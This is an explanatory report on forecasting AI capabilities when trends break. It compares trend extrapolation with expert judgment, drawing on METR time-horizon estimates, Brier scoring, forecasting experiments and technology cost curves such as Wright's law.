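# Expert judgment and trend extrapolation in forecasting AI capabilities when trends break

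## What do extrapolation and judgment each do, and what is a structural break?

People who forecast AI capabilities estimate how well future systems will do at some task, and by when. In 2021 a group of paid forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics problems, to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022. The actual best score was 50.3%. Broadly, forecasters can either fit a curve to past scores and extend it, or weigh whatever evidence they have and name a figure. It is far from obvious which method will do better when the course of progress changes.

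Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past data and extending it, with no other information about the future. *Forecasting by Extrapolation* (Armstrong, 1984) defines it similarly, as methods that rely only on the history of the series. *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data* (Armstrong, 2001) states the basic assumption that the variable will continue to behave as it has in the past. In a judgmental forecast, a person weighs the evidence without a fixed formula. That evidence usually includes the trend.

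Extrapolation and judgment overlap a good deal in practice, because someone has to choose the series, the starting date and the curve before a computer can extend anything. Armstrong's example is the American price of gasoline, which rose from 1962 to 1981, steeply at the end, so an extrapolation from those years goes up. He questioned starting in 1962, since annual figures go back to 1935, and thought it reasonable to drop the Depression and the war and keep everything from 1946. Correcting for inflation removes most of the rise, except in the last three years. Armstrong would have trimmed those as well, for a reason that comes from economics rather than from the series. Collusion among oil producers had caused the run-up, and economists expect collusion to collapse.

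Such choices matter more when growth is exponential. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 196 days if the trend starts in 2019, every 131 days if it starts in 2023, and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. It estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025. A year of growth multiplies that by 2^(365/196), or about 3.6, on the trend from 2019, and by about 7 or 17 on the trends from 2023 and 2024. Extrapolating the three trends therefore gives a horizon of roughly 19, 37 or 90 hours a year later.

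Forecasters also have to choose which curve to fit. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compares eight curves on four measures of capability, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures, but on each of these several upward-bending curves predicted later data well, so the researchers could not determine a growth rate. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) pointed out that one well-known model of AI timelines depends heavily on exactly how much faster than exponential the growth will be, about which there is little data.

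People who forecast by judgment also use trends. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, describes historical frequencies and trend extrapolation as a pillar of the style of forecasting that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made popular. Armstrong's 1984 review cites experiments in which people who saw only the past data extended trends by eye as well as computers did. Many organisations combine the methods by letting a committee adjust a statistical model's forecast. This can also go wrong. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, a section of an online textbook, discusses an Australian tourism committee whose published forecasts stayed too optimistic.

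The methods differ, then, in whether the forecaster may override the curve's forecast. An extrapolator picks a series, a date and a formula and must accept the result, while a judge can decide that the same result is too conservative or too extreme and give a different one.

### Kinds of break

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates a data series, so a curve fitted to data from before the change forecasts later data poorly. Suppose the best AI system gains five points a year on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored as a percentage. The table extends the straight line through the first three years and compares it with three hypothetical continuations. The third uses an easier benchmark, where scores start higher.

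| Kind of break | Scores, years 1–3 | Old line, years 4–6 | Actual scores, years 4–6 | Actual minus line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift | 20, 25, 30 | 35, 40, 45 | 50, 55, 60 | 15, 15, 15 |
| Slope change | 20, 25, 30 | 35, 40, 45 | 40, 50, 60 | 5, 10, 15 |
| Ceiling | 70, 80, 90 | 100, 110, 120 | 95, 97, 98 | −5, −13, −22 |

In a level shift, the series jumps once and then returns to its old pace, so the old trend line stays wrong by the same amount. In a slope change, the pace changes and the error grows. Both invented series are at 60 in year 6, so the old line has the same error for each that year, but the year 7 score would be 65 after the level shift and 70 after the slope change. Real breaks can combine the two.

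A benchmark's scores must flatten as they approach 100%, even if the systems keep improving at their old rate. The benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates better systems from worse. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND. Epoch AI responded in October 2025 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks into a single scale. Scores also tend to follow an S-curve between the minimum and maximum, and the steep middle of the curve can be mistaken for a structural break.

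Whether a series has broken depends partly on the curve it is compared with, and fast growth alone is not a break. A time horizon that goes from 10 to 20 to 40 to 80 minutes at equal intervals is doubling steadily, and its logarithm rises in a straight line. Someone who draws a straight line through the raw figures 10 and 20 will expect 30, see 40, and perhaps announce a break even though the doubling rate has not changed.

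Errors and changes in measurement can also produce false breaks. According to Armstrong, the economist Robert Solow noticed in a 1957 paper that his figures for 1943 to 1949 ran parallel to the earlier ones but above them. Solow spent half a page explaining this "structural shift", which a critic then traced to arithmetic mistakes. A milder case occurred in AI when METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026. Its estimate for one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because the tasks were different.

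Some changes happen where no earlier data exist, so there is no trend to break. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, give the example of a Maori looking out to sea in October 1769, who could not have predicted Captain Cook's arrival and had no word for the cannons on his ship. An observer on the Moon with a good telescope could have predicted it. An AI system's first success at something nobody had tried to measure resembles Cook's arrival as seen from the shore. With no earlier data points, extrapolation gives no forecast, so judgment has to be compared with some other baseline.

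### The forecasters and their scores

Domain experts have professional knowledge of the field being forecast, which here is usually AI. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions, though some people now use the word for anyone with a good general forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on 169 members of the two groups who took part in the same tournament in 2022. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the institute's standing panel, which also includes members of the public.

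Open crowds are larger and less selective. Anyone can enter a forecast on the website Metaculus, which pools the entries into its Community Prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* contrasts this with the site's Pro Forecasters, a small group of top professionals. Company leaders see models before release and have a commercial interest in what outsiders believe about them. Sarma and colleagues note that some of these leaders expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, within one to four years. Scenario writers such as the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, set out a dated sequence of events and often attach probabilities to parts of it.

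Membership in a forecasting group is less informative than it might seem. Sempere observed that his own team, Samotsvety, expected much more change from AI than the superforecasters the Forecasting Research Institute had recruited. He also suspected that short-term questions teach people to expect slow change, which could mislead them over longer periods.

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts gave 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3% to the outcome that occurred in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts scored (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835 and the superforecasters (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955. If AI had fallen short, the scores would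 have been 0.007 and 0.0005. Giving a lower probability therefore improves the score slightly on each question where the event does not happen, but worsens it much more on the rare question where it does.

The score also rewards honest reporting. Someone who believes the probability is p but reports q can expect a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)² and is lowest only when q = p. Statisticians call scoring rules with this property proper, and Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, regard the property as essential to honest and careful forecasting.

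For a quantity such as a test score, forecasters give a spread of possible values. The 95th percentile is the value they think the result has only a 5% chance of exceeding. A well-calibrated forecaster, one whose stated chances match how often things happen, should still see a result above it on about one question in twenty, so one such result does not prove the forecast bad. Five in ten questions would suggest that the spread was too narrow or centred too low. But ten questions about AI may all depend on the same technical advance, in which case the five misses may amount to only one.

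A forecaster's score doesn't mean much by itself. Astral Codex Ten points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. To judge forecasters, one has to compare them on the same questions and against simple baselines, such as extrapolation or the no-change forecast, in which a quantity stays where it is.

### Foreseeing, recognising and adapting

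Predicting a break can mean foreseeing it, recognising it soon after it begins, or forecasting well once everyone has recognised it. A forecaster may be good at one of these and poor at the others.

Foreseeing a break is the hardest. Castle and colleagues list six conditions for it:

- the break is predictable at all;
- information relevant to it exists;
- the forecaster has that information in time;
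- the forecasting model includes it;
- there is a workable way to choose the right model;
- the resulting forecasts are accurate enough to use.

Castle and colleagues separate the regular forces that move a series from the outside events that shift it. In their example, the demand for money depended on prices, incomes and interest rates until the Banking Act of 1984 allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts. The past data contained no sign of the Act, but someone following the legislation could have known about it. Such cases give judgment its clearest potential advantage over a fitted curve, but it is unclear how often forecasters realise that advantage. Castle and colleagues had no clear-cut economic example of a break that somebody forecast before it occurred.

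Recognizing a break takes less information than predicting one. Before the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, there was no usable information for forecasting the earthquake, but once the wave was moving, instruments like those already used in the Pacific could have provided a warning to the coasts. For a data series, Castle, Doornik and Hendry, in *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, treat a run of growing errors in the same direction, like the 5, 10 and 15 in the table above, as the sign that a trend has shifted. Real series are noisy, however. A single result five points above the line could easily be luck, and a forecaster who redraws the line after every such result will mostly be fitting noise.

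Adapting to a break means deciding how much weight to give past data. After a level shift, the old slope is still useful and only the starting point needs to change. After a slope change, the forecaster has to estimate a new slope from the few data points since the break. Methods that adapt quickly avoid repeating the same error, but their forecasts are more erratic, even when the trend is stable. Forecasters can use a formula to recognize a break and adapt to it, with no human insight beyond the choice of method, so success at either task is weak evidence for expert judgment.

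### Why counting only the breaks misleads

Judging forecasters only on the occasions when a trend broke can favor those who always exaggerate, as Lerch and colleagues showed with a simulation. They generated 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, each the sum of a part that a forecaster could know and a larger part that was pure chance. The best possible forecaster reported the knowable part, and an "extremist" reported the same figure plus 2.5. Across all cases, the best forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 against the best forecaster's 1.35. Those outcomes were high largely by chance, which no honest forecast could have included, and the extremist's extra 2.5 happened to offset it.

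*Predicting the Next Big Thing*, by Denrell and Fang (2010), concludes that accurately predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor forecasting ability. Their formal model implies this, and data from two laboratory experiments and from professional forecasts in the *Wall Street Journal* are consistent with it. Giving forecasters credit for such predictions also gives them a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that if nobody checks the forecasts of disasters that never came, forecasters can build a reputation on a lucky alarm without being penalized for false ones.

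In a hypothetical run of twenty quarters of AI progress, two contain a break. A bold judge gives a 90% chance of a break every quarter, and a cautious judge gives 10%. On the two quarters with breaks, the bold judge has a Brier score of 0.01 and the cautious judge 0.81, where lower is better. Over all twenty quarters, the bold judge averages 0.73 and the cautious judge 0.09. Scoring only the quarters with breaks therefore favors the bold judge. The remedy in the 2023 paper is to group forecasts by what the forecaster said and then look at what happened. Grouped this way, the bold judge gave a 90% chance of a break twenty times, and a break occurred in two of those quarters.

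Quiet periods mislead in the opposite direction. Sempere imagines a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, that has a 2% chance of occurring each year. Until it occurs, which may take decades, people who say 2% will have a slightly worse record than people who say zero. If it comes in the fiftieth year, the Brier scores of those who said 2% add up to 0.98 over the whole period, against 1.00 for those who always said zero. Even with the catastrophe included, fifty years of forecasts barely separate the people who had the odds right from those who said there was no risk.

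## When a series changes course, do people or statistical models forecast better?

Research on this question began with predictions about individual people. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a patient would recover or a parolee would reoffend. In clinical prediction, an expert judges from the person's file. In statistical prediction, a formula fitted to past cases combines the information. Meehl concluded early on that the existing studies strongly favored the formulas, according to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work.

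*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions about human health and behavior with those of statistical formulas. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the clinicians did substantially better in only 6% to 16%. The remaining studies showed little difference. This is good evidence against trusting experts to combine routine information in their heads. It is weaker evidence about forecasting when a trend breaks, because a clinic usually sees similar patients from year to year, and a fitted formula ought to do well in those conditions.

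Meehl himself described an exception, in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg. We should lower the forecast. Broken legs are too rare for anyone to estimate their effect on cinema visits from data, but the effect is obvious. Forecasters now call such a fact a broken-leg cue. In *Judgmental Forecasting*, Onkal-Atay, Thomson and Pollock count the use of these cues among the main benefits of human judgment, because a cue may reveal that a series is about to change.

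The broken-leg example is persuasive partly because it is so clear. For a yes-or-no prediction, overriding the formula improves accuracy only if the formula would have been wrong on more than half of the occasions the forecaster picks. A formula that is right 90% of the time leaves few errors to correct, and someone who overrides it for every plausible reason will mostly replace correct predictions with wrong ones. A general feeling that things are different now can easily be mistaken for a cue as clear as a broken leg. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2014) calls for evidence from people who make such claims, and mentions the investors in Dutch tulip bulbs and internet stocks who thought past experience no longer applied. It also advises against unstructured adjustments to forecasts and reports that following this advice reduces error by 72%, although that figure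 comes from a single comparison.

### Forecasting breaks from the data alone

People often defend judgment by arguing that it can adapt when circumstances change and a statistical model no longer fits. O'Connor, Remus and Griggs (1993), in *Judgemental forecasting in times of change*, tested this with ten time series with five kinds of discontinuity at two levels of random variation. Weichselbaumer (2025), in *Wisdom of crowds and forecasting time series subject to structural breaks*, describes the design in more detail. The forecasters were 17 students at the University of Hawaii who knew that a series might change upwards or downwards, slowly or abruptly. They saw some past data and then forecast a stable stretch, a stretch containing the change, and a steadier stretch afterwards.

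In O'Connor and colleagues' study, students forecast significantly worse than simple statistical models, both during the change and after it. Their percentage errors rose when the change came, then fell, but stayed higher than before. Errors were larger for downward series, and it made no difference whether the change was abrupt or gradual. O'Connor and colleagues thought that the students were reacting to random fluctuations as if they were meaningful, especially in the more variable series. According to Weichselbaumer, the students also tended to treat the break itself as noise and to expect the series to return to its original level.

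The sample was small, and the seventeen students had only the numbers to work from. The experiment therefore tests how well people spot a pattern, but doesn't show whether knowledge of the subject would have helped. Similar experiments have had similar results. Weichselbaumer describes one by Becker and colleagues in 2009, in which 120 students forecast series without being warned of breaks. The students had trouble dating the breaks, and half of them forecast three breaks in series that had two. In another, by Durbach and Montibeller in 2018, 96 students forecast numbers they were asked to imagine were share prices. After a sudden drop, they leaned towards the old average and underestimated the chance of another drop.

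Averaging the forecasts of several people removes some of these errors, because mistakes that differ from person to person can cancel out. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, the average forecast was more accurate than 109 of the 120 students. Weichselbaumer's own test had 71 people and 12 series, most of which jumped at the sixteenth period to between a third and three times the previous value. The group's median forecast was generally more accurate than the individual forecasts, but the group still struggled to predict the direction and size of the jumps because the earlier values gave nobody any information about them.

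In laboratory studies, human judgment has sometimes improved statistical forecasts. Armstrong and Collopy (1998), in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, reviewed 47 studies, including one by Sanders in which people revised statistical forecasts of simulated data. The revisions improved accuracy somewhat when the series had little noise, especially when the past data had a visible step. Willemain found that revisions improved forecasts of artificial series, but in a later study of 24 series from a forecasting competition, revisions gave no advantage. So people can sometimes correct a model that has handled an obvious step badly, but they have much less to correct when the series is noisy or the model is already good.

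### System neglect

The students in Hawaii seem to have overreacted to some movements and underreacted to others. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, give business examples of both errors. Xerox overreacted in the late 1980s, when it moved substantial resources into an X-ray method of making computer chips because Japanese manufacturers were doing so. The industry never made the switch. The bicycle maker Schwinn underreacted a decade earlier, when it dismissed the mountain bike as a fad and lost its dominance of the American market as a result. Massey and Wu studied when people make each error.

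In their experiments, a computer draws colored balls from one of two bins. It starts with a bin of mostly red balls and, before each draw, may switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue ones. After each ball, participants state the probability that the switch has happened. They know the chance of a switch before each draw, called the transition probability q, and how different the bins are. A single ball is weak evidence of which bin is in use if 60% of the balls in the red bin and 40% of those in the blue bin are red, but strong evidence if the figures are 90% and 10%. The ratio of the two percentages, here 1.5 or 9, is the diagnosticity d.

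The correct answer takes two steps to calculate. Let p be the probability, after the last ball, that the computer has already switched bins. If it has not, it may switch before the next draw, which raises the probability to p + (1 − p)q. The participant should divide this by the probability that the red bin is still in use to get the odds of a switch, then multiply the odds by d if the next ball is blue or divide them by d if it is red.

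Massey and Wu (2003), in *Understanding Under- and Over-Reaction*, use the example of a red ball followed by two blue ones. The correct probability of a switch after each ball depends heavily on the system that produced it:

| System | After the red ball | After the first blue ball | After the second blue ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and noisy (q = 2%, d = 1.5) | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Unstable and precise (q = 20%, d = 9) | 3% | 72% | 97% |

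A person who looked only at the balls would give the same answer for both systems. An answer of 50% would be 40 points too high in the stable, noisy system and 47 points too low in the unstable, precise one.

Massey and Wu's system-neglect hypothesis is a milder version of this. They propose that people respond mainly to the signal, here the sequence of balls, and give too little weight to the system that produced it. The idea comes from Griffin and Tversky, who found that people judge evidence more by how striking it is than by how reliable it is. Four heads in five tosses seem like better evidence of a biased coin than 20 in 30. But if the coin is known to favor one side or the other by a given amount, the 20 in 30 are much stronger evidence, because the strength of the evidence depends on the surplus of heads over tails, which is 10 rather than 3. Applied to breaks, the hypothesis predicts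 relatively more overreaction in stable, noisy settings and relatively more underreaction in unstable settings with clear signals. It does not predict which error is more common overall.

In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago each judged 18 sequences of ten balls, drawn from 12 systems that differed in the chance of a switch (q) and in diagnosticity (d). Massey and Wu paid them by a proper scoring rule, then estimated which values of q and d would best explain their answers. People allowed for differences between the systems, but not nearly enough. They answered as though a 2% chance of a switch were about 3.4% and a 20% chance were about 10%. They treated a diagnosticity of 1.5 as roughly 2.1 and a diagnosticity of 9 as roughly 5.5.

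This experiment is weaker evidence that people overreact to noise. The median answers showed underreaction to blue balls in 11 of the 12 systems, but the mean answers, which the 2003 chapter reports, showed overreaction in six and underreaction in six. Random errors could also look like underreaction, because someone whose correct answer is 97% has little room to err upwards. To address this, Massey and Wu ran a second experiment with 32 students, using sequences for which the correct answer was close to 40%, 50% or 60% regardless of the system. The predicted pattern still appeared in 23 of 27 comparisons between systems.

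A third experiment gave much clearer evidence of overreaction. Fifty students had only to predict the color of the next ball, and they were right 64% of the time, against 69% for someone applying the correct arithmetic. They changed their predictions 16.1% of the time, compared with 11.3% under the correct arithmetic. Participants should start predicting blue once the probability that the next ball will come from the blue bin passes 50%. Students first did so when the true probability averaged only 11% in the most stable and noisy system, but waited until it averaged 90% in the most unstable and precise one.

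Other researchers have found the same pattern in tasks closer to business forecasting. In *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011) found that people forecasting time series overreacted to their forecast errors when the series was relatively stable and underreacted when it was relatively unstable. The bias reduced their accuracy more in the stable series. Seifert, Ulu and Guha (2023) found a similar pattern among people setting prices when a change of regime was possible.

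Practice makes little difference. Li, Massey and Wu (2025), in *Learning to detect change*, gave each of 240 students 20 sequences from a single system and showed them after every sequence when the switch had happened. The predicted pattern appeared in 43 of 48 comparisons between systems, and still appeared in 40 of the 48 in the last four sequences. On average, the students earned 14.7% less than they would have with the correct arithmetic. The limited learning occurred mostly in systems with precise signals. In some of the other systems, the reaction that would have worked best on one sequence often did badly on the next, so the feedback could mislead them.

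These experiments are simpler than real forecasting because the participants knew how often switches happened and how reliable the signals were. Even so, they used those facts too little. Someone forecasting a real series has to guess both, perhaps from a history with only one or two breaks. Advice to react more or less is therefore useless without some idea of how often the series breaks and how noisy it is.

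### Why a shift in level defeats a fitted model

Statistical models also make systematic errors after a break. In *Forecasting Non-Stationary Economic Time Series* (1999), the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry traced the worst failures of economic forecasts mainly to shifts in the level around which a series moves. Many economic models assume that a series will return to its normal level after straying from it, which works well until that level changes.

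Suppose a series has long varied around a level L of 50, and closes half of any gap in each period. The equation is:

next value = L + 0.5 × (current value − L) + noise

Now suppose L rises permanently to 70 and the series settles there. A forecaster still using the old equation forecasts 50 + 0.5 × (70 − 50) = 60 for the next period, then 55, then 52.5. The series stays around 70, so the errors are about 10, 15 and 17.5. They grow because forecasts further ahead are closer to the old level of 50. The same thing happens if L is a rising trend line, because the equation keeps bringing the forecast back towards the old line.

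A no-change forecast would be 70, which is right apart from the noise. After a break, this crude method can beat a much better-informed model because it has no old level to return to. Exponential smoothing moves the forecast part of the way towards each new value, so it also leaves the old level behind, even if nobody notices the break. Comparisons between people and models therefore depend a good deal on which model is used. The students who expected a series to return to its old level made the same error as the equation, and a simple adaptive formula would have avoided it.

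Economists can also repair the equation with an intercept correction, which adds the latest error to the equation's constant. Onkal-Atay and colleagues mention this as an automatic form of adjustment. In the example the latest error was 10, so the forecast goes from 60 to 70. But the latest error also contains noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of s and is independent from one period to the next, the corrected forecast has an average squared error of 2s², because it is affected by both the last period's noise and the next period's. Without the correction, the average squared error is s² if nothing has changed, and m² + s² if a shift makes the equation miss by m every period. After such a shift, the correction therefore lowers the average squared error if m is larger than s. In the example, this means the standard deviation of the noise must be below 10.

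A forecaster who does not know m has to infer it from the errors so far, which again requires deciding whether a few surprising values mean anything. A fixed rule will sometimes get this wrong, but exciting news won't make it react more strongly.

### Forecasts in companies, markets and a pandemic

*On Knowing When to Switch from Quantitative to Judgemental Forecasts* (1991) reports that, in a test on real business series, expert judgment was better than quantitative methods at estimating the size, start and duration of temporary changes. The quantitative methods were better when the pattern stayed constant. Temporary changes are a favorable case for experts. A manager who has planned a sales promotion knows when it starts and ends, while a lasting break often has no announced date.

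Armstrong and Collopy describe studies by Sanders and Ritzman of warehouse planners who knew the business well and forecast only one day ahead. When demand varied little or moderately, an average of the planners' forecasts and the statistical ones was the most accurate. When it varied a lot, the planners' forecasts alone were the most accurate. This is almost the reverse of the Hawaii result, where students did especially badly on the more variable series. The planners probably did better because they knew the reasons for some of the variation that looked like noise in the data.

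A 1996 review by Webby and O'Connor also favored judgment when experts knew the field well, particularly for short-term forecasts. Armstrong and Collopy link this to experts being fairly good at estimating the current level of a series, which matters most over short periods. According to Onkal-Atay and colleagues, extensive studies have repeatedly found security analysts more accurate than statistical models. Analysts can talk to a company's managers and read its announcements, which gives them information that a series of past earnings doesn't contain.

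Companies adjust their statistical forecasts far more often than important new information could justify. Armstrong and Collopy cite a survey of forecasters at 96 American corporations in which about 45% said they always adjusted statistical forecasts and 9% said they never did. Some motives have little to do with accuracy. Of 45 managers at a large conglomerate, 64% thought forecasts were frequently politically motivated.

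Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from the supply chains of four companies to study which of the planners' adjustments helped. In three of the companies, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that the planners were too optimistic.

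The difference between large and small adjustments makes sense if planners need a definite reason, such as a promotion or a lost customer, before they make large changes to a forecast. Small changes are more likely to be tinkering. A 1999 experiment by Goodwin and Fildes, described by Onkal-Atay and colleagues, supports this. Participants forecast regular series interrupted by occasional special events. They changed the statistical forecasts when these were reliable, and ignored them when the forecasts would have been a good starting point for an adjustment. So even people who sometimes have a real reason to depart from a model may do so at the wrong times.

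During the COVID-19 pandemic, case and death counts changed course repeatedly while people and models forecast them in real time. Bosse and colleagues, in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022), asked researchers and volunteers to forecast cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. They compared this crowd's combined forecasts with an ensemble, which combined the models that other teams had submitted to a public forecasting hub. Their score is lower, and therefore better, when the forecast ranges are narrow and contain the outcome. Two weeks ahead, the crowd's score was 11% better than the ensemble's for cases, even though the crowd was overconfident, and 26% worse for deaths.

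One plausible reason is that deaths follow cases after a few weeks, so a model can use recent cases to predict them. Future cases depend more on new restrictions, changes in testing and people's behavior, which the volunteers could read about in the news. The modelers often adjusted their models by hand, so the comparison is not purely between people and formulas. The scores also average over all the weeks, so they do not show who was better at the turning points. When Bosse and colleagues repeated the exercise in the United Kingdom in the summer of 2021, the crowd and the ensemble of models did about equally well, though the results were sensitive to the scoring method.

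The business and COVID-19 results look more favorable to human judgment than the laboratory ones, and the main difference is what the forecasters knew. Onkal-Atay and colleagues cite two experiments in which people who knew the context of a series forecast it more accurately than people who did not. One exception is that professional and academic currency forecasters beat several statistical methods even though they saw only the data given to the models. However, they were trained in reading price charts, which students in an experiment are unlikely to be.

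Judgment tends to improve on a model when the forecaster has relevant information that the model lacks, and to do harm when the forecaster has only the same numbers and sees patterns in their noise. However, Armstrong and Collopy cite laboratory studies in which extra information reduced accuracy, sometimes while people's confidence grew. In a 1995 follow-up to the Hawaii experiment, Remus, O'Connor and Griggs told people about coming discontinuities. More accurate information led to better forecasts, but participants still reacted to noise by giving too much weight to the most recent values, and so did not make full use of what they had been told.

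## Have experts or trend curves forecast technology better?

Warehouse planners and security analysts improved on statistical forecasts because they had recent news about the coming days or months. Technology forecasts are usually for years ahead, when such news is less useful. Trend curves are also hard to improve on because the costs of many technologies have fallen at fairly steady rates for decades.

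### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former head of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In the general form of Moore's law, the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year:

cost after t years = starting cost × e^(−mt)

With m = 0.1, the cost falls by 9.5% a year and halves in about seven years. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for airplanes in 1936, instead relates cost to cumulative production x, the number of units ever made:

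cost = B × x^(−w)

The forecaster fits the constants B and w to past data. Each doubling of x cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−w), called the learning rate, which is about 20% when w = 0.32. The rate can change. *Probabilistic Techno-Economic Assessment of Medium-Scale Photoelectrochemical Fuel Generation Plants* gives silicon solar modules a learning rate of 25% over forty years, but 32% from 2006 to 2020.

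The two laws usually give similar forecasts, because production also tends to grow exponentially. If x grows as e^(gt), then under Wright's law cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m = wg. The forecasts differ when production growth speeds up or slows down. Suppose production has doubled every three years at a learning rate of 20%, so that costs have fallen by about 7% a year. If new subsidies make production double every year, costs will fall by 20% a year under Wright's law but still by 7% under Moore's law. Someone who expects the subsidies can therefore use the existing Wright's law curve to forecast a change in the slope of the cost trend, provided the learning rate stays the same.

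Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six laws for predicting technology costs on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each law to the data up to a past year and compared its forecasts with later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Accuracy varied about ten times more between technologies than between laws. One formula, which combined time and production, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. The test gave Wright's law some advantage by supplying later production figures, which a real forecaster would not have.

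*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law had only a slight advantage over Moore's law. The two laws usually missed in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts would do little to reduce the error when a trend breaks.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated Moore's law as a random walk with drift:

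log cost next year = log cost this year + average yearly change + noise

A random walk with drift starts from the latest cost, as a no-change forecast does, so it adjusts immediately to a one-time jump or drop in cost. It then projects that the cost will keep falling at the old rate. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk was more accurate on average than a fitted trend line, especially over short periods.

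The model also gives a realistic margin of error. If the yearly noise is independent, with a standard deviation of K, and the forecaster estimates the drift from n past changes, the variance of the error τ years ahead is K²(τ + τ²/n). The first term comes from future noise and the second from error in the estimated drift. With K at 0.1, or roughly 10% a year, a ten-year forecast is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5 when n is 20, and about 1.7 when n is 5. Many series have short histories, so the second term can matter as much as the first.

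Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies. They kept several with clear structural breaks in the data, but the breaks were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless. For example, they estimated that solar modules had roughly a 5% chance of costing at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. This is evidence that a simple curve can remain useful despite occasional breaks, though not that it can predict them. The tests also somewhat favor curves. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten years of price and production data for each technology, which excludes new technologies and many that failed early.

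Experts have also made large and lasting errors. According to Farmer and Lafond, American forecasts of nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. They list herding, shared information and vested interests among the reasons expert opinion can be biased, but still recommend using expert forecasts alongside curves.

### Energy costs

The most direct comparison is *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021). It tests expert forecasts and four models based on Moore's or Wright's law against actual costs in 2019. The expert forecasts came from elicitations, which are structured surveys of specialists, run between 2007 and 2016. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a European Commission summary, lists the six technologies with the necessary data as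 nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which make hydrogen from water.

The models' median forecasts were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Actual costs also fell outside the experts' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges much more often than outside the models'. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030, the experts again generally gave narrower ranges than the models, so overconfidence is probably part of the problem.

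Both methods missed the same break, and their median cost forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. Experts could have known about some of those policies, which a cost curve does not include, but this did not make their forecasts better.

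The sample is small. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a statement from the climate research centre CMCC, warns against concluding that models beat experts in most cases. The forecasts extended at most ten years ahead and covered one period. Two of the technologies are kinds of wind power and two are kinds of electrolysis cell, so the six results are fewer than six independent tests.

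Wind power shows that experts and trend curves can fail in different ways. Onshore wind costs fell by 28–36% between 2014 and 2019. Specialists surveyed in 2015 had expected a much smaller fall, even in a scenario they gave only a 10% chance. Extrapolating the past learning rate of 10–20% per doubling of capacity would have done no better, because the actual rate over those years was 35–46%. Offshore, some studies showed costs rising between 2000 and 2014, so a trend curve would probably have forecast further increases. The specialists correctly expected offshore costs to fall instead, but they badly underestimated the drop, which was 28–49%.

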